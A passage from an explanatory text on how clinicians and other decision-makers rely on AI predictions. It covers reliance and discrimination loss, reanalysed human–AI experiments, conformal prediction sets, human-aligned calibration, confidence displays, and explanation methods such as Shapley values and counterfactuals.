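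| The AI's two clues | $\lambda$ | Doctor alone | Best use of both estimates | Doctor who ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both new to the doctor | 0 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| One new, one she already has | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| Both ones she already has | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

In the last row the AI's estimate is sound, but the doctor does worse with it than without it, because she gives two of her four clues double weight. The gain from advice is the value of the new information minus the harm from using it badly. In the middle row, the potential gain is 0.021 and the harm is 0.004.

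Amin and colleagues find that the effect of AI advice depends on the overlap. When the overlap is low, advice helps even a person who ignores the overlap. When it is intermediate, advice from a weak AI does harm and advice from a stronger one helps. When it is high, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two combined. At all three levels, if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best.

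That last conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people never learn. The model also assumes bell-shaped uncertainty and a person who knows exactly how accurate each source is, so a hospital couldn't simply look up its boundaries. It is more useful as a guide to buying a new prediction model. An improvement in accuracy adds little to what the radiologist knows if it comes from making better use of the X-ray, which she already reads well. A less accurate model that uses information she never sees could help her more.

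### Why "follow it when it is right" is no guide

Nobody can collect likelihood ratios for every consultation, so a clinic may prefer a general rule about when to follow the model. The usual standard, following the model only when it is correct, can't serve as that rule (see the first section). Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) still treat it as the ideal in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers disagree about how to define it.

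A clinic might look back at 100 cases in which the model and the clinician disagreed about whether a patient had cancer. Because the answer is yes or no, exactly one of them was right in each case.

| Quality of the scan | Disagreements | Model right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Poor | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The clinician would have been right in 60 cases if she had always followed the model, in 40 if she had never followed it, and in 80 if she had followed it only on the good scans. She could have used this last rule because she can see whether a scan is good before she knows the diagnosis.

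A researcher who judged her by whether the advice was correct would still count 20 of those decisions as mistakes. She accepted wrong advice on five good scans and rejected correct advice on 15 poor ones. But if scan quality is the only information she has, no other rule would have done better, and she can't learn anything from those 20 cases.

The usual definition also treats every such mistake as equally serious. Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that a person may wrongly follow a model that was about as likely to be right as she was, or make the worse error of following one that was much less likely to be right.

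### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure a person's reliance on a model by comparing the person's score with two others. The baseline, 60 in the example, is the score from the better of two simple policies: always following the model or never following it. The benchmark, 80 in the example, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each source is right in cases like the present one and chooses accordingly. This decision-maker follows the model in 50% of disagreements, so 50% is the appropriate level of reliance. A person who scores above 60 achieves complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone.

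The difference between benchmark and baseline, 20 in this case, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two sources case by case. The framework expresses losses as fractions of it:

$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$

$R$ is the benchmark, $R_\varnothing$ the baseline and $B$ the person's actual score. $R^m$ is the best score available to somebody who follows the model exactly as often as this person does but picks the cases perfectly. Reliance loss is thus the cost of following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the cost of following it in the wrong cases. ("Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not treating people unfairly.)

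| What the clinician does | Reliance | Score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on good scans only | 50% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follows it | 0% | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random half of each group | 50% | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Follows it on 40 good scans and 30 poor ones | 70% | 60 | 72 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

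The clinician who follows the model in a random half of cases relies on it at the right rate, but she does worse than if she had followed it every time. An auditor who checked only how often she overrode the model would find nothing wrong.

The table also has two clinicians who score 60 but need different help. One always follows the model, even where her own judgement is better. The other follows it 70% of the time. She is already trying to be selective but often picks the wrong cases, so a reminder to be more sceptical might make her reject more good advice. It would be more useful to tell her that the model does badly on poor scans, and showing her how reliable each prediction is might also help.

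Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. They also note that a person can rely on the model in the wrong cases because she misjudges either the model or her own ability. For example, a clinician with high discrimination loss may know that the model struggles with poor scans but not realise how well she reads them herself.

### Three experiments reanalysed

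Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. All three recruited members of the public through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the experiment had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. A simple model was right 87% of the time on reviews outside its training data.

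| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction, with influential words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of predictions that participants followed. They concluded that the more a display encouraged people to follow the model, the more they trusted it and the better they did, though with some loss of independence. But trust also rose when the researchers highlighted words at random, and even when they told participants, falsely, that the model was right only 50% of the time. This last effect largely disappeared when they added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". More trust led to better answers in this experiment because the model was much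 more accurate than the people, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped.

In the reanalysis, always following the model would have beaten the participants in every version of the experiment. The benchmark was only slightly above the score from always following the model, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

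They also found that highlighted words and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance loss, but discrimination loss was lower with the statement. They suggest that knowing the model's accuracy helped people recognise where it was better than they were. This explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, because participants saw the same figure beside every review and could not have used it to work out which predictions to doubt.

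Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies of explanations, the model was usually so accurate that it would have done better without the person. To avoid such a mismatch in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they chose questions on which people and the model were about equally good. Each of the 1,626 participants worked on one of three tasks, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed the one based on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. That task had 20 multiple-choice logic questions. The model answered 65% of them correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly.

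About 100 people worked without help. Four other groups of about the same size saw the model's answer and its confidence, and three of these groups also saw explanations. The first of the three saw an argument for the model's answer, and the second saw arguments for its top two answers. The third saw an argument for the model's answer, plus one for its second choice when the model's confidence was low. The researchers adapted the arguments from a test preparation book, so the arguments were probably clearer than anything software could have produced at the time.

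All four groups did better than either people or the model alone. Those who saw only the answer and its confidence did about 20% better, in relative terms, than unaided people. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on this. An argument for the model's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the extra correct answers and the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the model too much.

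The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants also achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. This suggests that a warning that the model is right only 65% of the time would not have helped much, because people needed to know which answers were likely to be wrong.

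The division between the two losses is partly a matter of definition, however. $R^m$ is calculated as if someone who follows the model too often does so in the cases where this does least harm. Reliance loss is therefore the smallest loss possible at that rate of reliance, and any further loss counts as discrimination loss. If an explanation persuades people to accept bad answers they would otherwise have rejected, much of the damage can appear as discrimination loss, although most people would call it over-reliance. The reanalysis therefore does not refute Bansal and colleagues' worry about persuasive explanations.

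In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had people read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predict whether the police would arrest them again within three years. The profiles came from a sample of 3,523 cases, and 42% of these offenders were arrested again. Participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw a statistical tool's estimate from the start, while others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

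Participants frequently predicted an arrest even after putting its probability well below 50%. The tool's estimate led many of them to change their probabilities, but they rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. A researcher who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that people largely ignored the tool.

The researchers also found no sign that the tool's estimate acted as an anchor, though they had expected it to pull people towards it if they saw it first. People who answered before seeing the estimate ended up closer to it than those who saw it first, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants spent ten seconds or less on half of all cases, so many may not have thought hard enough to form their own view.

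Guo and colleagues scored probabilities and yes-or-no predictions on the same scale and found that participants did better when they gave probabilities. Participants who had the tool's help gave better probabilities than unaided participants, but the two groups' yes-or-no predictions were about equally good. A decision alone can therefore hide the tool's influence, which is a reason to ask clinicians for a probability as well when studying how they use a score.

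They also challenged the finding that the order made no difference. The baseline and benchmark differed between the two groups, so equal accuracy did not mean equally good use of the tool. By their measure, people who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss. But in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeat the analysis with a more cautious method and appear to describe the opposite result for reliance loss, while stating that all the conclusions agree. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the reanalysis is weak evidence for asking people to answer first.

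The participants in these experiments had little information that the model lacked. They read the same reviews, questions or profiles, so they could improve on its predictions only by interpreting that material better. The clinician who can feel the lump does have extra information, but these experiments can't show how well people use it. The participants were also novices, as they were in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

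### What a clinic would need to use the framework

Telling whether a clinician followed the model or simply agreed with it requires knowing what she would have decided without it, and few clinics record this. In the hotel review and LSAT experiments, participants who had help never answered on their own first, so the reanalysis had to use the distribution of human answers to the same item in place of their own judgement. That may be adequate for averages over hundreds of people, but a hospital that wants to advise one doctor needs that doctor's own first opinion.

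The record should also include how sure the clinician was. An ideal decision-maker who knows only that she said "cyst" can't tell whether she was guessing or had made a confident judgement based on an examination. The clinician knows which it was, so she might even beat a benchmark calculated from records that leave this out. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues use people's decisions as evidence of how much unrecorded private information those people had.

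The clinic also needs to know how bad each kind of error is. In the scan example, every correct answer counted equally, but the clinic in the last section treated a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements the model indicated cancer and the clinician expected a cyst. If a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm, following the model every time would lead to 40 needless biopsies, or 40 units. Following it only on good scans would lead to 5 needless biopsies and 15 missed cancers, or 5 + 15 × 9 = 140 units. The appropriate level of reliance is now 100%, even though the model is wrong in 70% of the disagreements about poor scans.

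The same point complicates the re-arrest experiment. The reanalysis treated a missed re-arrest and a false alarm as equally bad, so predicting a re-arrest when its probability was 30% counted as a mistake. For someone who considered a missed re-arrest three times as bad as a false alarm, that prediction would have been right. Fogliato and colleagues also examined real sentencing decisions and found signs that judges consider the gravity of the crime as well as the risk of another crime. A benchmark based only on re-arrest would misrepresent how well a judge with several aims had decided.

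A clinic that draws its rule from only ten cases could easily get it wrong. If the model is right in 30% of disagreements about poor scans, there is a 15% chance that it will be right in at least half of the first ten. With 50 cases, the chance that it will be right in at least half falls well below 1%. But if the clinic also wants to take account of the patient's age and the type of lump, it will soon have only a few cases in each group, and the source that looks better in a group may do so only by chance.

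Guo and colleagues faced this problem because almost every review or profile is unique. Their main analysis treats the experimental data as the whole truth, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know in advance which source was right about each item. This exaggerates how much better people could have done, so they also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and testing the resulting rule on held-out data. They report that their conclusions held, including the finding that discrimination loss was the main problem in the LSAT experiment. The size of the possible improvement is less certain, especially with only 20 questions.

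Finally, the framework allows only a choice between the person's answer and the model's. That suits a yes-or-no question, but the clinician at the start of this section combined a score of 14% with what she had felt and arrived at 6%, which might match neither the model's estimate nor the one she would have made alone. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work. For now, a clinic can check its clinicians' combined estimates by comparing them with the outcomes, as it would to check a model's calibration.

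## Showing how reliable a prediction is

Participants in the LSAT experiment saw the model's confidence in each answer, but most of their loss came from following the model when they shouldn't have. A display of reliability is useful only if it separates good predictions from bad ones and people can act on the difference. The table uses invented figures to show seven signals a clinic could give about the patient with the lump.

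| Signal | What the clinician sees | What it reveals about this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right for 88% of patients" | Nothing that sets her apart from other patients |
| Accuracy in similar cases | "Right for 17 of 20 patients under 40" | How the model does on patients who share one feature with her |
| Probability | "14%" | How often patients with her score have cancer, if the model is well calibrated |
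| Interval | "14%, probably between 6% and 25%" | How uncertain the 14% is |
| Set of possible answers | "Cyst or cancer" | Which diagnoses remain plausible at a chosen error rate |
| Warning | "Few patients under 40 in the training data" | That the model has little experience of patients like her |
| Refusal | "No score" | That her case failed a test the developers set |

The model's accuracy in similar cases looks like the most useful of these, but the more similar the cases have to be, the fewer there are. If the model got 17 out of 20 predictions right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

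The clinician's threshold rule uses only the average of the plausible risks, so if she has to decide now, she should do a biopsy at 14% whether the interval runs from 13% to 15% or from 6% to 25%. A wide interval is a reason to find out more first, if she can do so easily.

Developers often convert a probability into a confidence score, which is the probability of the more likely outcome. For this patient, "14% risk of cancer" becomes "no cancer, 86% confident". The two are equivalent, but the second makes it seem safe to send her home even though her risk is above the 10% threshold. When one error is much worse than the other, the clinic should show the probability of the outcome that would be worse to miss.

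The display should also round the confidence figure. A Microsoft design guideline recommends matching the precision of a displayed number to the system's performance, because overly precise figures raise expectations too far. Google's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, asks what a user should do differently at 87% than at 85.8%, and suggests leaving confidence out if it would not affect the decision.

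### Does a confidence score help?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores on 72 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 40 people, guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, shown as the number of times out of ten it was correct for similar people. The researchers had found this confidence to be well calibrated.

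When participants could not see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often whatever the confidence was. When they could see it, they switched more often if it was above 80% and seemed to switch less often if it was below 60%. Designers hope for this pattern, but the final answers were no more accurate.

The reason is that, in this task, the model was more accurate than the participants at every level of its confidence. Overall, it was right 75% of the time, and they were right 65% of the time on their own. Because there were only two possible answers, the model must have been right in most disagreements, even when its confidence was low. Someone who knew only its confidence would therefore have done best to follow it every time.

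The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by using a model that was not given marital status. But that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%), so knowing marital status helped those participants little. A confidence score is more useful to a clinician who does better than the model on some of the cases where its confidence is low.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

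When there are many possible answers, a model can give a short list instead of one answer with a probability. Conformal prediction makes such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For example, a clinic whose model gives each of several skin conditions a probability could use the method to turn those probabilities into a list of possible conditions.

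1. The clinic chooses the coverage, which is the share of sets that should contain the true diagnosis. Here it is 90%.
2. It collects 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the developers did not use to train the model.
3. It gives each patient an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had eczema and the model gave eczema 70%, the score is 0.3.
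4. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
5. For a new patient, it works out the same score for every possible diagnosis and keeps those that score 0.85 or less. These are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 15%.

A patient's set of possible diagnoses is larger when the model is less certain. If the model gives a new patient 55% for a harmless mole, 30% for melanoma and less than 15% for any other diagnosis, her set is "mole or melanoma". If it gives another patient 95% for a mole, his set is just "mole".

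The method works because the new patient makes 100. If she comes from the same population as the other 99, the error score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her set contains the true diagnosis. With $n$ past cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

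$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument assumes nothing about how good the model is. A poor model simply produces long lists.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the rate for a particular group can be lower. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and their sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 200 have rare conditions and a rate of 70%. Then 760 + 140 = 900 sets are correct, or 90%, but a patient with a rare condition has a 30% chance that her set omits it. The clinic could calibrate separately for groups that it can identify in advance, but it needs enough cases in each. With fewer than nine cases, the formula gives no usable cut-off at 90%.

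Coverage also depends on which past patients the clinic used to set the cut-off. With 99 of them, the long-run coverage for a given cut-off could easily be between about 84% and 95%. If the clinic buys a new camera or starts seeing a different population, the guarantee doesn't hold until the clinic calibrates again.

### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with three tasks: naming an object from a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

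People given conformal sets were moderately more accurate on all three tasks than people given three fixed answers. On the emotion task, for example, they scored 59.1% against 55.4%. The conformal sets were shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 answers) and helped most when they contained only one answer. They had no consistent effect on speed.

The trial did not compare the sets with a single answer and its probability, which most models already provide. On two of the tasks, people with sets were less accurate than the model's top answer alone (67.2% on the emotion task). People also tended to do worse with the sets than without them on some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

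*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found that people were consistently more accurate when they had to choose from the model's prediction set than when they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. This held at all the settings worth using. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

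The researchers also tune coverage. A shorter list makes the choice easier but omits the right answer more often, so the best setting depends on the people using it. Their algorithm tries different settings and learns from each answer. The researchers assume that someone who picks the right category from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it.

Participants had no private information about the photographs, so the result doesn't justify requiring a doctor to choose from a list. If the list omits the true diagnosis, a doctor who must choose from it will be wrong, even if she would have been right on her own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a way to keep such harm below a chosen rate, but they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy.

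### What to do with a set

A decision-maker can work out the best action from a calibrated probability and the relative harm of each kind of error. A prediction set lists possible answers without their probabilities, so it doesn't determine the best action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the optimal use of prediction sets "underdefined" for this reason.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that prediction sets are the right way to express uncertainty for people who want the best result they can count on in all but a chosen share of cases, such as the worst 10%. Economists call this result the value at risk. The paper also proves that these people should use a max-min rule, which means finding each action's worst result over the answers in the set and choosing the action whose worst result is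 least bad. It gives an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, for building sets suited to this purpose.

Suppose a missed melanoma does 9 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1. If the prediction set is "mole or melanoma", waiting could do 9 units of harm and a biopsy at most 1, so the doctor should do the biopsy. If the set is just "mole", waiting does no harm, so she should wait.

But this form of caution doesn't account for how bad the excluded cases are. If melanoma has a probability of 12%, it falls below the 15% needed to enter the ordinary conformal set above, so a doctor following the rule would wait. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, compared with 0.88 for a biopsy, so she should do the biopsy. A set built differently could include melanoma, but value at risk still doesn't depend on how severe the worst 10% of results are. A hospital that worries about a rare and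 deadly disease needs much higher coverage, with longer lists, or should go back to using probabilities and losses.

### When a calibrated probability misleads

Probabilities also have a weakness when the person using them has other information. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a score of 14% and another 100 a score of 20%, and is perfectly calibrated for both groups. The clinician writes down her impression of each patient before she sees the score.

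| Score | Clinician's impression | Patients | Cancers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Probably a cyst | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 14% | Suspicious | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 20% | Probably a cyst | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 20% | Suspicious | 50 | 17 | 34% |

Among patients whom the clinician expects to have a cyst, those with the higher score have the lower risk. This could happen if old scars look alarming on a scan and the model has no record of past operations. When a scar has raised the score to 20%, the clinician recognises the scar and is rightly unconcerned.

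At a threshold of 10%, she should biopsy everyone except patients who score 20% and who she thinks have a cyst. But no sensible person would biopsy a patient at 14% and not a similar-looking patient because the second patient's score was higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such cases exist even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide. In these cases, anyone who treats a higher score as a reason for more concern will make worse decisions than the available information allows.

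The solution they propose is alignment. A model's confidence is aligned with a person's if the outcome never becomes less common when either one rises and the other does not fall. The size of the largest violation is

$\max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \left( \Pr[Y=1 \mid a, h] - \Pr[Y=1 \mid a', h'] \right)$

where $a$ and $a'$ are values of the model's confidence, $h$ and $h'$ are values of the person's, and $Y=1$ means that the outcome occurs. In the table it is 12% − 6%, or 6 percentage points. The more misaligned the two are, the more a sensible decision-maker can lose.

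A hospital can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately for each level of the clinician's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. Here, the hospital would replace the two scores with the four rates in the last column. This method requires the clinician to give her impression before she sees the new score and not to count it again afterward.

The evidence that showing a prediction's reliability helps is mixed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks involving paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities. People became more confident of an outcome as the model's confidence in it rose, including where they should not have. People with advice ranked cases better than the model alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

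They followed this with a card game, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly picked card was red or black, then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three groups of about 100 players, but the researchers varied its alignment between groups by biasing which cards players saw. Players in the better-aligned groups corrected a first guess that was not the best one more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

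That figure overstates what a hospital could gain from changing its software, because those groups saw different cards. A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with probabilities realigned using data from another 302 players. Their final guesses were only about two percentage points better than that group's. The realignment removed less than half of the largest violation, so a more thorough one might help more.

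The best way to display a model's confidence for a decision may differ from the best way for training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised judging probabilities with help from an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. The researchers showed the AI's confidence in three ways, and the displays best calibrated to the AI were not necessarily the best for learning. A hospital that uses a model to teach junior doctors should therefore test them without it.

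### Confidence in words

A language model can write that it is "fairly sure" or "90% certain" of a diagnosis. These words are generated text like the rest of its answer, so they need the same check as any other score. The hospital can collect a few hundred answers with known outcomes, group them by the phrase used, and count how many in each group were right. If 70% of the "fairly sure" answers were right, staff should see that figure, since one doctor may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 90%. The hospital should repeat the count after any change to the model or its instructions, which could change how it uses these phrases.

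### Warnings and refusals

An out-of-distribution warning appears when a case is unlike those in the training data. Software can produce one by measuring how much a patient's recorded data differ from those of past patients. The warning gives the clinician a reason to doubt the score, but it doesn't indicate whether the score is too high or too low.

Such a warning can only be based on recorded data. If a model has no input for family history, the recorded data for a patient with a rare inherited condition may look ordinary, so the absence of a warning does not show that the model suits her. A note about missing information can partly make up for this. Google's guide gives the example of a running app that suggests a route after dark. It recommends telling the runner that the app has no data on street lighting, rather than just telling her to be careful, so that she can check the lighting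 herself.

Developers can also program a model to give no score when its confidence is low, leaving the case to a person. This makes sense only if the person does better on those cases. In the income experiment, people were less accurate than the model even where it was least confident, so withholding its predictions would probably have made the results worse. Withholding a score also hides information that a doctor could have combined with her own.

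### How each display goes wrong

A hospital can use its own records to detect most failures if it stores what appeared on the screen, the clinician's first impression, the decision and the outcome.

| Display | How it goes wrong | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Staff trust or distrust every prediction equally | They override the model as often where it is strong as where it is weak |
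| Accuracy in similar cases | The group is too small, or its members differ in ways that matter | The figure jumps from month to month, or differs sharply within the group |
| Probability | The model has lost its calibration, or conflicts with what staff know | Far more or fewer than 14% of patients at 14% have cancer, or risk falls as the score rises among patients with the same first impression |
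| Interval | Staff choose whichever end suits their first impression | Decisions follow first impressions more closely when the interval is wide |
| Prediction set | Staff stop considering diagnoses that are not on the list | Staff miss a rare disease more often than before, mostly when the list omits it |
| Confidence in words | The phrases do not match how often the answers are right | "Very sure" answers are right no more often than "fairly sure" ones |
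| Warning | It appears so often that staff ignore it, or it marks the wrong cases | Staff dismiss it at once, or predictions with a warning are as accurate as those without |
| Refusal | Staff take a missing score to mean a low risk | Patients without a score get fewer biopsies than similar patients did before |

Reading all of these signals would take longer than most consultations allow. For the lump, the clinic could start with "about 14 in 100 patients with this score have cancer" and add a second line only when the clinician can act on it, such as by asking about a family history that was missing from the model's input.

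## Choosing an explanation

A clinic that shows a score and its reliability may also want to show how the model arrived at the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) judges explanations by three qualities. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation, plausible if it makes sense to a person, and useful if it helps the person reach a goal, such as making a better decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so a clinic can't choose one just by asking its doctors which they find convincing.

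The table lists six common kinds, each with a wrong conclusion that users could easily draw from it.

| Explanation | How software produces it | What a user can learn | What a user may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | It compares predictions with and without each fact | How far each fact moved this prediction from the average | Changing the fact would change the outcome |
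| Counterfactual | It searches for the smallest change to the inputs that alters the output | How close the case is to the threshold | Making that change would help the patient |
| Similar past cases | It finds the records closest to this one | What happened to a few patients who look alike on file | This patient will fare the same way |
| Rule | It searches for conditions under which the model nearly always gives this output | When the model gives this output | The output is nearly always right under those conditions |
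| Readable model | Developers restrict the model to a few inputs and simple arithmetic | How the model reaches every prediction | Anyone who can read the model will notice its mistakes |
| Written reasons | A language model composes them | What one could say in favour of the output | The text records how the model reached the output |

### Feature contributions

Suppose a simple model makes a prediction for the patient with the lump from her age, a blood test and her family history. The average prediction for all patients is 10%. Her age adds 6 percentage points, the blood test adds 3, and the absence of cancer in her family subtracts 5, so her prediction is 14%.

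These contributions are Shapley values. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally, and developers now use it to divide a prediction among its inputs. The software starts from the average prediction and reveals the patient's facts one at a time, recording how each one changes the prediction. For facts that are still hidden, it typically substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

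The size of each change depends on the order, because some facts matter more in combination. In this invented model, a raised blood marker is more worrying in an older woman.

| Order of facts | Age | Blood test | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood test, history | +4 | +5 | −5 |
| Age, history, blood test | +4 | +5 | −5 |
| Blood test, age, history | +8 | +1 | −5 |
| Blood test, history, age | +8 | +1 | −5 |
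| History, age, blood test | +4 | +5 | −5 |
| History, blood test, age | +8 | +1 | −5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +6 | +3 | −5 |

With $n$ facts, the contribution of fact $i$ is

$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{earlier facts and } i) - v(\text{earlier facts}) \right]$

where $v$ is the average prediction given the facts revealed so far. Three facts have six possible orders. The Colorado child welfare model has 461 inputs and far more orders than any computer could try, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts.

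Shapley values always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the patient's, so a clinician may assume she can remove an input's effect by subtracting its value. Suppose she learns that the laboratory mixed up the blood sample. Subtracting the test's 3 points gives 11%, which is still above her 10% threshold. But the 3 points are an average over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. If she runs the model again on age and family history alone, she gets 9% and should wait. The table shows that the test adds 5 points once the model has the patient's age.

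Sun describes another method, which deletes a single input and measures the change in the output. For this patient, it would give 8 points to age and 5 to the blood test, while the Shapley method gives 6 and 3. A third method, LIME, fits a simple model to the predictions for similar cases and reports that simple model's weights. A clinic that changes its explanation software may therefore see different contributions for the same patient and model.

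Contributions are most helpful for seeing whether the model used a given fact. If family history is on the list, the clinician knows that she shouldn't lower the 14% again because the patient's relatives are healthy. But this depends on how the software fills gaps. If it uses values from similar patients instead of all patients, it can credit an input that the model ignores, because that input is correlated with one the model uses. A hospital that wants to know whether its model uses ethnicity should ask which method produced the list.

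The list doesn't show whether the prediction is right. If the model doubled its risk estimate for everyone, the same patient would start from an average of 20%, with contributions of +12, +6 and −10, and end at 28%. The numbers would still add up. The list also doesn't show what to change.

### Counterfactuals and recourse

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. If $x$ is the patient's recorded data and $f$ is the model, the software looks for the altered record $z$ that solves

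$\min_z \; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) < 10\%$

where $d$ measures how different two records are. It might find that the patient would have scored under 10% with a blood marker of 28 instead of 35, or if she had been five years younger. Which of these counts as the smaller change depends on how many units of the marker the developers treat as equal to one year of age. That is their choice, and another team could make it differently and show the clinician a different explanation.

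A counterfactual can help a doctor decide whether to repeat a measurement. If the score would have been under the threshold had the lump measured 4 millimetres smaller, and two radiologists measuring the same lump often differ by 5 millimetres, a second measurement could change the decision.

But a counterfactual, like the what-if tools described earlier, is not advice about what would help the patient. A drug that lowered the marker would lower her score by hiding a sign of cancer, without removing the cancer.

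Recourse is an action a person can take to get a different decision. Some recourse tools restrict the counterfactual search to inputs that people can change, such as savings but not age. More ambitious methods also model the effects of actions. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of at least 50. She earns $30,000 and has saved $5,000, so she scores 40. A counterfactual search that changes only her income would find that she needs a raise of $10,000. But if she would save a quarter of any raise, each extra $1,000 in income adds 1.5 points to her score, so a raise of about $6,700 is enough.

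The lender's model doesn't contain the figure of a quarter, so somebody has to find it out or assume it. If the figure is wrong, so is the advice. Even sound recourse is only advice on how to change the decision. An applicant who borrows from her brother to raise her savings gets the loan without becoming better able to repay it. That may suit her, but a doctor doesn't want a lower score for its own sake. To choose a treatment, the doctor needs estimates of the patient's risk under each option (the "predictions under interventions" described earlier), which neither a counterfactual nor a recourse tool provides.

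Counterfactuals may be more useful for teaching. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people at a Brazilian telemedicine company. It was developing a model to flag unreadable heart traces before patients left the clinic, because many lived in remote areas and would struggle to return. The interviewees saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the model's output, and a counterfactual image, in which a normal trace replaced the faulty part. Almost all thought the heat map was best for technicians at work. The researchers recommend the counterfactual for training, where technicians can compare a bad trace with a good one.

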